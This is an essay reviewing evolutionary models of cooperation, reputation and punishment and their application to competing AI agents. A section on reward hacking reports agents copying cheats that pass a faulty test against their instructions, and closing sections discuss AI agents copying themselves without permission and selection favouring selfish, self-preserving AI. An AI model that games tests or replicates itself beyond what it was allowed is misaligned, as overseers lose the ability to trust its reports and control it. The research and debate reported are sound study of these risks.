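The leading eight social norms sustain cooperation if everyone agrees on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework as one in which a central authority observes what everyone does and assigns reputations. Without that authority, agents have to judge each other themselves, and a single mistake can lead to further disagreements.

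Suppose agent A misreads something agent B did and wrongly concludes that B is bad. A then refuses to help B and thinks the refusal is justified. The agents that still think well of B see an unjustified refusal and give A a bad record. When one of them later refuses to help A, any agent that still approves of A will disapprove of that refusal too.

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated this process in populations of 50 agents. Each agent kept its own list of which others had good or bad records, saw 90% of other agents' interactions and misread 5% of what it saw. An agent that helped lost 1 point, and the recipient gained 5. Each of the leading eight strategies competed in separate simulations against unconditional cooperators and exploiters.

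Under four of the norms, including simple standing and stern judging, exploiters made up more than 99% of the population over time. These norms give a bad agent a good record when it refuses to help another bad agent, so exploiters could regain good records by refusing to help each other. Stern judging also made its followers' lists random, so they no longer separated cooperators from exploiters. Under a fifth norm, everyone came to regard everyone else as bad, and nobody helped.

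Two more norms went through the same cycle as tit-for-tat, in which unconditional cooperators allow exploiters to return. Only a norm called consistent standing persisted, making up 89% of the population. It resembles stern judging, except that two agents with bad records should help each other, which lets them regain good records. Even under this norm, the cooperation rate typically stayed below 70%.

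These failures come from agents disagreeing, so anything that brings their judgements closer together should help. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that agents could share and discuss what they have seen. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) found that graded scores can also help, because a single misread act then lowers a good agent's score slightly instead of changing the agent's reputation from good to bad.

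### One judge among many

AI agents could make judgements agree in another way, because many copies can share one list of records. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models a population of 100 people who keep private records and copy strategies that earn more. They sometimes meet an artificial agent whose strategy never changes. The model treats all copies of this agent as a single judge because they never disagree.

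Without an artificial agent, hardly anyone cooperates under simple standing, stern judging or shunning, and cooperation stays below 65% under image scoring. An artificial agent that helps only those it considers good raises cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, even if it takes part in only a small fraction of all interactions. Under stern judging and shunning, it must take part in a larger share, but cooperation then jumps and becomes almost universal.

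The people in the model respond by becoming less careful about whom they help. Under simple standing, most end up helping everybody, because the artificial agent withholds enough help from exploiters to make exploitation unprofitable. Unconditional cooperators can therefore thrive as long as the artificial agent refuses to help exploiters, but they would be vulnerable to exploitation if a developer made it more lenient. Pires and Santos found that an artificial agent that helps everyone lowers cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, because exploiters benefit from its help.

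In this model, selection never acts on the artificial agent and people can't imitate it, so the result doesn't show that careful judges would themselves survive competition.

### New names, shared names and updated models

All of these norms depend on an agent's record staying attached to it. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, cooperators trust strangers, and the most trusting cooperators outcompete the others. If agents can change their names freely, an exploiter can do so after every deal and collect 3 points each time, while honest agents earn 2.

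Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when people were beginning to trade online under invented names. They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers must accept poor treatment at first. Suppose a newcomer must help its first partner and get nothing back. An exploiter that loses 1 point this way, gains 3 by cheating its next partner and then changes its name averages 1 point per meeting, while an honest agent that keeps its name for ten meetings averages 1.7.

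Every honest newcomer loses 3 points to the dues, compared with being trusted at once. Friedman and Resnick proved that this loss is largely unavoidable in a big population whose members occasionally make mistakes, because no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation while agents can easily get new names. An entry fee of a little over 1 point would also deter name-changers in the example, but it would keep out honest agents that expect to earn little.

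They also suggested using encryption to issue each person a single free pseudonym that can't be replaced. For AI agents, the pseudonym would probably have to belong to the person or company responsible for them. Otherwise, an operator could start a thousand agents in an afternoon and claim a thousand names.

Records are much more informative when copies share a name. Suppose an agent learns of 1% of all deals. It will probably know nothing about a partner that has made only one deal. But if the partner is one of a thousand copies that share a name and have each made one deal, the agent has almost certainly learned of at least one of those deals. If the copies behave alike, *k* rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

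However, copies that serve different users may not behave alike, and none of them bears the full loss from damaging the shared record. Suppose one defection reduces the thousand copies' combined payoff from future cooperation by 20 points. The copy that defects gains 1 point, and its share of the loss is only 0.02. If it cares only about its own user's payoff, it will defect, and so will the others, until the record is worthless. Strategic copies with a single owner avoid this problem because the owner bears the whole loss. Intrinsically cooperative copies avoid it whoever they work for, which gives them an advantage as a group over strategic copies with separate users.

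After a model update, an agent's old record may no longer describe how it behaves. If partners treat the updated agent as a newcomer, it has to accept the worse treatment that newcomers get all over again. An honest agent that is updated every ten meetings then averages 1.7 points instead of 2. If partners accept the old record, an owner can build up trust with a cooperative model and then replace it with one that exploits them.

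Each partner may still prefer to accept the record. If one update in ten turned a cooperator into an exploiter, helping a recently updated agent would earn 1.7 points on average, compared with 0 for refusing. But owners gain more from turning a cooperator into an exploiter when partners accept old records more readily.

### What it takes to deter a free rider

Refusing to help works when agents deal with each other in pairs. Suppose instead that ten agents run a joint project. Each can contribute 1 point, and the project triples all contributions and divides the total equally among the ten, including any who contributed nothing. An agent gets back 0.3 of each point it puts in, so contributing lowers its payoff by 0.7. If all ten contribute, each earns 2. A free rider among nine contributors earns 2.7.

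Now suppose each agent can fine a free rider 0.3 points, and loses 0.1 points each time it does. Two fines would still leave the free rider with 2.1 points, more than the 2 it could earn by contributing. Three would leave it with 1.8, so at least three of the other nine agents must be willing to punish to make free riding the worse choice. If projects draw their members at random from a large population, punishers have to make up about 26% of it for contributing to earn more than free riding on average.

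Punishers have trouble spreading when they are rare. A lone punisher that contributes to a project with nine free riders and fines them all ends up with −1.6 points. Each free rider gains 0.3 points from the contribution and loses 0.3 to the fine, so it breaks even.

Punishers can also disappear after they have succeeded. When everybody contributes, there is nobody to fine, so contributors that would never punish earn exactly as much as punishers. These second-order free riders can become common by neutral drift. Once punishers fall below 26% of the population, free riders again earn more than contributors.

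However, selection against punishers is weak when free riders are rare. If 1% of agents free ride, a punisher on average meets 0.09 free riders per project and loses 0.009 points by fining them, while a contributor gives up 0.7 points per project. A very small reward for punishing could therefore keep enough punishers in the population, even though a reward of that size would not be enough to make agents contribute.

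### People who punish strangers

Many people punish others without any material reward. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play a similar game in groups of four. The groups changed after every round so no two participants met again. For each unit of money a participant spent to punish someone, the target lost three.

A participant who cared only about money would never have punished, because any improvement in the target's behaviour would benefit other people. Yet 84% punished at least once, mostly targeting those who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and declined when it was not. Participants said free riding made them angry, and Fehr and Gächter proposed that this anger motivated the punishment.

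These punishers resemble agents that value punishing for its own sake. They make a group safer for everyone, including contributors that don't punish. Anger motivates agents to punish, but selection still works against them, because even an agent that enjoys fining free riders loses 0.1 points with each fine.

### Punishment can enforce almost anything

One way to keep punishers in the population is to punish those who don't punish. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) analysed moralistic agents, which punish anybody who breaks a rule and anybody who fails to punish a rule-breaker. If the punishment is severe enough, such agents can be stable once they are common.

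As the paper's title suggests, the rule being enforced need not be useful. Suppose the ten agents must each destroy 1 point, to nobody's benefit. Disobeying saves 1 point, so four fines of 0.3 are enough to make everyone obey, and everyone ends up with −1. The fines only have to exceed what an agent saves by disobeying, whether or not anyone gains from obedience. A population of AI agents could enforce honest trading in this way, but also a ban on dealing with outsiders or a price-fixing agreement that harms customers.

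Punishing non-punishers also doesn't stop drift when nobody breaks the rule, because nobody can see who would have failed to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a remedy in which agents pay into a fund for fines before the project starts. Others can see who doesn't pay, even when there is no free rider to punish.

Exploiters can use punishment too. Many models allow agents to punish only free riders, which assumes that punishment serves cooperation. David Rand and Martin Nowak (2011) dropped this restriction in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*. Agents in their model could contribute to a shared project, free ride or stay out, and each type could punish any of the three. Punishment no longer increased cooperation, and for a wide range of payoffs selection favoured substantial punishment of cooperators. Rand and Nowak concluded that punishment mostly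 serves to protect the punisher against competitors. Their experiments with people were consistent with the model.

### Learning agents with records, partners and fines

Dasgupta and Musolesi's main experiments combined punishment with reputation and partner choice. Five agents learned by trial and error over 2,000 episodes, each with ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some versions, agents chose their partners by reputation. Depending on the version, agents could punish their own partner, an agent from another pair, or both after each round, even if the agent they punished had cooperated.

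An agent gained 1 point of reputation for cooperating and lost 1 for defecting. It gained 2 for punishing a defector and lost 3 for punishing a cooperator. Punishing took 10 points of reward from the punisher and 3 from its target, but an agent that punished a defector also received a bonus. When the bonus was 7 points, for a net loss of 3, agents never learned to punish, and every population ended in defection. Choosing partners by reputation made no difference. When the bonus was 12 points, for a net gain of 2, every version of the experiment produced cooperation.

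Punishers' net loss was high compared with the damage they did. An agent that punished a defector lost as much as the defector did, whereas Fehr and Gächter's participants could take away three times what they gave up. If punishers had lost less, reputation might have been enough. The agents learned to choose cooperators as partners nearly every time. They showed no general preference for punishers, but when they could punish only their own partners, they came to favour agents that had punished defectors.

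Agents that could punish only their partners at first punished cooperators as well as defectors, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 episodes, they began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. Punishment then became rare because few defectors were left to punish for profit, and about 10% of agents kept defecting. Populations that punished agents from other pairs cooperated more but earned less in total, because they never stopped punishing some cooperators.

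Dasgupta and Musolesi say that the 12 points could represent either an outside reward, such as the right to take a defector's property, or an inner one. Both kinds of agent behave the same way while learning, but one that takes property has more resources afterwards, while one that merely enjoys punishing has 10 points less each time it punishes. If agents with more resources are copied more, the enjoyment will die out unless punishing also gets the agent better partners or treatment.

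### Good values and good behaviour

Reputation records and fines both depend on what an agent did, so neither rewards its motive. In a 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund observe that selfish agents who help to keep up their reputation scores have the same effect on others as true altruists, because both may help regardless of whom they are helping.

In the experiments that Nowak and Sigmund review, people gave more in early rounds, when a good reputation could still benefit them. This suggests that some of them were calculating. Others gave even though they knew nobody would find out.

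Reliable records make this kind of calculation riskier. Suppose an agent with a bad record loses mutual cooperation in its next ten meetings, which would have earned it 20 points. Defecting in a deal that looks unrecorded gains 1 point, so it raises the agent's expected payoff only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. Permanent, easily searched logs could raise that chance above 5% in most deals. A careful strategic agent would then cooperate almost everywhere and earn the same as an intrinsic cooperator, so better records can remove the strategic agent's advantage without giving intrinsic cooperators one.

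Fines have a similar effect on contributors. When three others are ready to punish, both types contribute. But a strategic agent will leave the punishing to others unless it gets something in return. In the last round of a project, or among strangers, only agents that care about fairness or about punishing will punish. These agents benefit their groups but earn slightly less than other contributors.

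Caring about others doesn't necessarily make an agent willing to punish. An agent that values everyone's gain may be reluctant to take 0.3 points from a free rider, or to refuse help to an exploiter that needs it. Such a softhearted cooperator weakens the group's defences much as a second-order free rider does, although its motives are better. A lone exploiter earns more than cooperators once softhearted agents make up two thirds of the population if agents know every record, or 58% if they know 80% of records.

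In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 simulations, cooperation lasted much longer when they left out unconditional cooperators. Surprisingly, cooperation was also more robust when exploiters tried to invade more often. Frequent invasions harm unconditional cooperators and keep them from becoming too common, but their numbers drift upwards during long periods without invasions.

Stern judging has a similar effect, because it gives a bad record to anyone who helps a bad agent. Suppose 5% of agents have bad records and nearly everyone else helps selectively. A softhearted agent loses 1 point whenever it helps one of the 5%. Under stern judging it also misses the 3 points its next partner would have given it, so it falls behind by about 0.2 points per meeting, compared with 0.05 under simple standing. But stern judging is one of the norms that fail worst when agents disagree about records. Populations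 that judge privately may therefore have to tolerate softhearted agents and rely on more selective cooperators to keep exploiters out.

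## Experiments that put language models under selection

Most of the agents considered so far follow fixed rules or learn only from rewards. Language models have habits from their training, and they can follow instructions, explain their choices and write their own strategies. Since 2024, several research groups have let language-model agents compete in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. In these experiments, the more successful agents survive or others copy them.

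### Advice from the survivors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had populations of twelve agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each round, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, chose how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so only third parties could repay a donor. Donors saw what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before it, and so on for up to three rounds.

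The six richest agents survived each generation. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own versions and joined the next game. Each run lasted ten generations, and all its agents used the same model.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose substantially in three of five runs. With GPT-4o it fell slightly in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose in several runs and then fell sharply. In the three successful Claude runs, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to confirm it, but Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of generosity at the start for cooperation to grow, much as reciprocators need a minimum share of the population to outscore exploiters.

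In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents ended up somewhat richer with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. Even in the best run, the survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in only six generations. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that donations could therefore have risen or fallen just because new agents rewrote the strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) later added the missing control, a population in which agents die at random.

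### Copying the users who do best

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied a much larger population and newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for strategies with a cooperative attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a selfish attitude, using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". The model described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which made all the decisions during play.

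The programs played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player contributes 1 point or keeps it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the players give up 1 point each. Contributions beyond that number are wasted.
- In the common resource game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows. If everyone harvests heavily in the first round, nothing is left for the rest of the game.

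The players were anonymous. Each saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's agent played four games. The user compared its payoff with that of one other user, chosen at random, and sometimes switched to that user's model and attitude. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the probability of switching was 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the other user's payoff minus the user's own. A user 0.1 behind switched 52.5% of the time, and one 0.1 ahead still switched 47.5%, so selection was weak. Models and attitudes also changed at random occasionally.

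The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Cooperative attitude, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

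In groups of 64, random changes keep reintroducing the cooperative attitude, which probably explains part of its remaining share. That share fell to between 3% and 6% when Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups partly because contributors get less back. In the public goods game, contributors recover half of each point they give in a group of 4 but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Defectors also have less to fear in large groups. One or two defections in a group of 4 can make conditional cooperators stop contributing, which hurts the defectors too, but one agent's choice in a group of 64 hardly changes the number everyone sees.

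The strategies were also easy to exploit in large groups. Claude's most typical cooperative strategy for the public goods game contributed whenever at least half of the other players had contributed in the previous round. In a group of 64, 31 exploiters could therefore contribute nothing for the whole game while 33 such cooperators kept contributing. Each exploiter would earn 2.03 points per round and each cooperator 1.03.

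Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection. Some groups of 4 consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their high payoffs attract imitators. But one of the paper's checks counts against this explanation. These chance groupings should matter less when each agent plays 16 games per generation instead of 4, yet the cooperative attitude's shares barely changed. Reciprocity within the small groups seems a more likely cause.

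The cooperative attitude declined in the collective risk game partly because cooperative strategies tended to waste points by contributing even when enough others already were. A defector in such a group keeps its point without harming anyone, so users had good reason to copy it.

Good results did not always require a cooperative attitude. In the common resource game with groups of 4, stronger selection reduced the share of agents with a cooperative attitude from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose slightly, from 91% to 94%. Gemini agents with the selfish attitude took over 87% of the population. Although they were instructed to look after themselves, in small groups these agents harvested with enough restraint to preserve the stock.

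### When agents can make agreements

Lasting partners, mediators and contracts raised cooperation in *CoopEval*, and they worked even better once Tewolde and colleagues applied selection. The researchers started with equal shares of the six models and ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, using the payoffs the models had earned against each other.

The table shows average payoffs, from 0% for universal defection to 100% for full cooperation.

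| Arrangement | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner in every round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |
| New partner each round, with records | 23–32% | not run |

Without an arrangement that rewarded cooperation, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. It also did badly under such arrangements because it failed to use them reliably. For example, it often did not hand its decision to a mediator even when this was its best option. Choosing partly at random lowered its payoff in both settings.

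Selection also removed agents that profited from others' weaknesses. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff of the six models at the start and the second-lowest at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts, but this mattered less once the models that occasionally defected became rare.

These simulations leave out much of what makes cooperation unstable in theory. The population only ever contained the original six models, so no new exploiter could arrive and no reciprocator could gradually become more lenient. The 99% for lasting partners shows that the models that cooperated well outcompeted those that didn't, but not that they could keep out a newcomer designed to exploit them.

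### Why records helped less

Tewolde and colleagues did not run the selection simulation for reputation because it required a separate payoff for each model against each other model, and these payoffs don't exist when partners change every round. Before selection, reputation records raised payoffs much less than the other arrangements did. Agents that saw only their partner's recent actions reached 32%. Those that also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved reached 23%, although the theory of indirect reciprocity suggests that this extra information should help agents tell justified refusals from unjustified ones.

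The simpler records worked well in some games. Payoffs reached 67% in a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest with another, and 41% in the prisoner's dilemma. They reached only 17% in the public goods game and 4% in a pricing game, where each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the last two games, most of the models defected at least half the time in the first round, so agents collected bad records from the start.

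The models also failed to reward good records. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. If partners respond this way, an agent gains nothing by giving up a point to earn a good record. The models did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had just defected. Their explanations mentioned doubts about the other players' intentions 58% of the time but did not mention reciprocity.

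Longer histories made cooperation worse, possibly because the models handle large amounts of information poorly. Tewolde and colleagues also gave the agents no shared norm for judging refusals to cooperate, so each agent had to decide for itself whether a defection was justified. They suggest that a few uncooperative agents may have spoiled every agent's record.

Letting agents talk may help them cooperate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, but they could post public gossip. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this gossip could sustain cooperation when agents read each other's messages before deciding.

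### Why the two studies disagree

Selection favoured selfish attitudes in one study and cooperative behaviour in the other mainly because the agents could respond to defectors in different ways. A player in the anonymous games can respond only by withholding its contribution, which also punishes the cooperators in its group. An agent with a fixed partner can direct its response at the defector. A contract can target defectors in a larger group by taking points from those who don't contribute.

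If the 64 players in the public goods game could sign a contract, a penalty of 1 point for each failure to contribute would make contributing the better choice, because contributing lowers a player's payoff by 31/32 of a point. Group size would not matter much, provided someone could identify the defectors and collect the penalty. However, Tewolde and colleagues tested groups of only two or three, so nobody yet knows whether language models could agree on such a contract in a group of 64.

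The studies also differed in whether the models knew which round would be the last. Willis and colleagues told the models how many rounds they would play, and the selfish strategies almost always defected in the last one. Tewolde and colleagues told their models that there was an 80% chance of another round after each one.

Finally, Willis and colleagues let cooperative and selfish attitudes compete, while *CoopEval* gave every agent the same selfish instruction. Selection in *CoopEval* could therefore only favour the models that were best at carrying out that instruction. Cooperation survived there as a way to earn points, so the result is encouraging for strategic cooperators but provides little evidence about agents that value cooperation for its own sake.

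### Rival attitudes in two-player games

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes compete in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent plays one partner at a time and can see exactly what that partner did. Four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote strategies for each attitude in response to three styles of prompt. Each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style went through 500 runs. In each run, a population of twelve agents evolved, with agents that earned more producing more copies, until a single attitude had taken over.

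When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, each would have taken over in a third of the runs by chance alone. The aggressive attitude took over in only 2% to 27% of runs. The cooperative attitude took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and the neutral attitude did so by a narrow margin in the other two.

Neutral drift seems to explain why the neutral attitude did so well. With the plainest prompt, Claude's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other more than 99% of the time, and each took over in about 49% of the runs. Agents behaved alike with or without instructions to cooperate, so selection could not favor either kind.

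Cooperators lost most of their advantage when agents made mistakes. In a harder test, eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The aggressive attitude took over in 52% to 77% of the runs, depending on the combination, compared with the 67% expected by chance. In most combinations, the cooperators did no worse than chance.

The cooperative strategies succeeded partly because the aggressive ones were poor. With the plainest prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies earned only 61% as much as its cooperative ones. When Zúñiga Bolívar asked Claude to criticise and improve its strategies, the figure rose to 91%. In populations that started with an aggressive majority and made no mistakes, aggressive takeovers then rose from 12% to 59%. Cooperators may therefore lose some of their advantage as models become better strategists.

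### Cheating that spreads by example

In all these experiments, a type of agent spreads by earning more, but agents can also imitate what they see others do, whether or not it earns them anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with more than 20,000 AI agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions forbade them to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and allowed them to report that the task was impossible.

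In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. In these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

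Agents were more likely to copy a cheat that had been approved, but cheating could spread without approval. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw one still copied it. Agents may copy a rejected cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that honest code always fails.

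Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

Good behaviour can disappear from a population even when bad behaviour has no payoff advantage, a case in which the replicator dynamics would predict no change. An agent that cooperates because it takes its standards from those around it may therefore stop cooperating if they do, and a comparison of payoffs would not reveal this risk.

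But the habit did not last long. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so a cheat had to stay in view or in memory to keep spreading. The task was not a social dilemma, because the cheating agents broke a rule without taking anything from each other.

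Some models resisted completely, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so resistance may depend on the setting.

### Peaceful agents in mixed company

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, a 2026 simulation by the company Emergence AI, suggests that how agents treat each other can also depend on which agents they live with. Its agents lived together for 15 days, had to perform certain actions to get the energy they needed to survive, and could commit crimes such as arson. Four worlds each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed the models.

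Euronews (2026) reports that the Claude agents were peaceful in a world with only Claude agents but contributed to crime in the mixed one. The mixed world recorded 352 crimes, and the count stopped rising after seven agents died. The world that ran only on Gemini 3 Flash recorded 683. The researchers call the change in behaviour "normative drift" and argue that an agent's safety may depend on the agents around it as well as on its own constraints.

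This is weak evidence. Emergence AI says it ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad pattern, but its published figures come from one run that it considered representative. The crime totals do not show what the Claude agents did or why. The agents may have imitated the others, retaliated against them or competed for scarce energy. A conditional cooperator might steal from a thief but would not start stealing from everybody. Agents in this world also died without leaving descendants, so the experiment does not show which types selection would favour.

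### Separating values from instructions and habits

None of these experiments shows that an agent valued cooperation for its own sake. The competing attitudes came from prompts, which the user could change with a single word. Where the researchers set no cooperative attitude, any tendency to cooperate came from training. A model may write tit-for-tat strategies because its training data includes many texts that praise them, and that habit might not extend to deals that look nothing like textbook games.

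Cooperating in the last round of a game can no longer bring repayment, so behavior in that round gives some evidence of whether a strategy cooperates in order to be repaid. In short test games that Willis and colleagues ran, most of the cooperative strategies from Claude and GPT did not defect noticeably more in the last round of the public goods game. Gemini's did, despite the cooperative prompt, which suggests that Gemini's strategies contributed at least partly to be repaid. The common resource game is less informative because the whole group gains if everyone harvests heavily at the end.

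A better experiment would train two copies of one model towards different goals. One would learn to care about its partner's payoff as well as its own, and the other only about its own. Both would then receive the same neutral instructions. The original model would serve as a comparison. Before any selection, the researchers would check that all three cooperate equally often in ordinary deals, and then test them in situations where their motives should lead to different choices.

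| Situation | Values the partner's gain | Calculates its own payoff | Cooperates from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find out what the agent did | helps | defects | helps if the deal looks familiar |
| Helping improves the agent's record but does nothing for the partner | stops helping | keeps helping | keeps helping if the deal looks familiar |
| The task is new, and helping is worth 10 points to the partner but brings no repayment | helps | refuses | hard to predict |

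No single row would be enough. For example, an agent that values the act of cooperating, whatever its effect, might keep helping in the second situation. The deals would also have to resemble the agents' normal work, because a calculating agent that suspects a test has a reason to behave well.

The researchers would then let the two trained versions compete, with users copying whichever earned more. They would need to choose carefully the share of safe deals, in which nobody can detect a defection. If 2% of deals were safe, a calculator would lead by only 0.02 points per deal. Under the copying rule that Willis and colleagues used, with payoffs scaled from −1 to 3, a cooperator that met a calculator would switch 50.1% of the time. In a population of 512, chance variation would easily obscure such a small advantage. If 20% of deals were safe, the lead would be 0.2 points and the cooperator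 would switch 51.2% of the time. Calculators should then grow from half of the population to 90% in about 90 generations.

That prediction assumes that agents cannot see each other's values. In a second version, agents could see which goal a potential partner had been trained towards and refuse to deal with that partner. Intrinsic cooperators should then become more common, because agents have good reason to avoid a partner that defects in a fifth of its deals. A third version would replace agents at random, to measure how much the population changes without selection. Every version would regularly add new exploiters, so that cooperators could not survive merely because no agent had tried to exploit them.

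## Who or what selects among AI agents

In the experiments with language models, researchers set the rule that determined which agents multiplied. In ordinary use, developers and customers choose which agents spread, each for their own reasons. If agents ever copied themselves without permission, nobody would make that choice. Cooperative agents could thrive under one of these arrangements and die out under another.

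### What passes from one agent to the next

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others. None requires DNA, and several parts of an AI agent could function as genes.

| What carries over | How it multiplies |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer runs more copies or builds the next model from them |
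| Prompts, memories and tools | Users copy a set-up that works |
| Design ideas and training data | Rival developers imitate a successful model |
| Goals | They travel inside the weights or the prompt |

An AI model's goals aren't stored separately from the rest of the model, so a goal can spread just because the model that has it writes good code. A goal can also disappear while the model continues to spread. When Willis and colleagues let users copy each other, a user could keep the same model and change only its attitude, from cooperative to selfish.

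Reproduction is an equally loose concept. A company that starts a thousand more copies of an agent reproduces it, and a rival that imitates the agent's training method partly reproduces it too, because only resemblance matters. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further and argues that selection can act on units that never reproduce.

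Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking whether a whole system can become a lineage. They would check whether it can start new instances by itself, pass on its prompts, memories, tools or code, and vary them, for example by rewriting or merging. They would also check what selection pressures it faces and whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory fails most of these checks, while an agent that edits its own memory and can rent a server passes several, even if both run on the same model.

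### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known argument that evolution will turn AI against people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) rests on three premises: selection will shape AI, selection favours selfishness, and the mechanisms that sustain altruism among people will fail between AIs and people.

Hendrycks argues that selection will shape AI because Lewontin's conditions hold. Companies adapt agents to different uses, build new versions on old ones and drop those that perform badly. Competition also pushes companies to give agents more autonomy and check them less, since a company that checks everything may lose to one that doesn't. The strength of selection depends on how varied the agents are, how fast they change and how hard their owners compete.

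Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He compares agents that must never break the law with agents that must only avoid getting caught. The second kind should do better overall because they can also break the law when nobody will notice. This is the same argument as the one for the calculator, and it too works only if other parties treat both kinds of agent alike.

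Hendrycks accepts that AIs might cooperate with each other. He doubts that they would cooperate with people, who may have little to offer them in return.

### Wolves, dogs and what "selfish" means

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. One is any process that meets Lewontin's three conditions, so that some kinds leave more successors. The other is blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, but it made many breeds meek, obedient and less selfish because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

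Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they think this describes AI so far. Developers decide which models to train and release, and have reasons to remove those that seem deceitful or hungry for power. AI development also differs from blind evolution because companies borrow ideas across lineages, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small variations to accumulate.

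Boudry and Friederich also distinguish selfish genes from selfish individuals. One could describe a spaniel's genes as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders, but the spaniel itself isn't selfish. An AI agent would be selfish in the ordinary sense if its own survival were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

An agent can exploit others without being selfish in that sense. A purchasing agent might obey its owner perfectly, accept shutdown without protest and cheat every supplier to save the owner money. Domestication would favour such an agent if owners like the results. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and could breed AI weapons.

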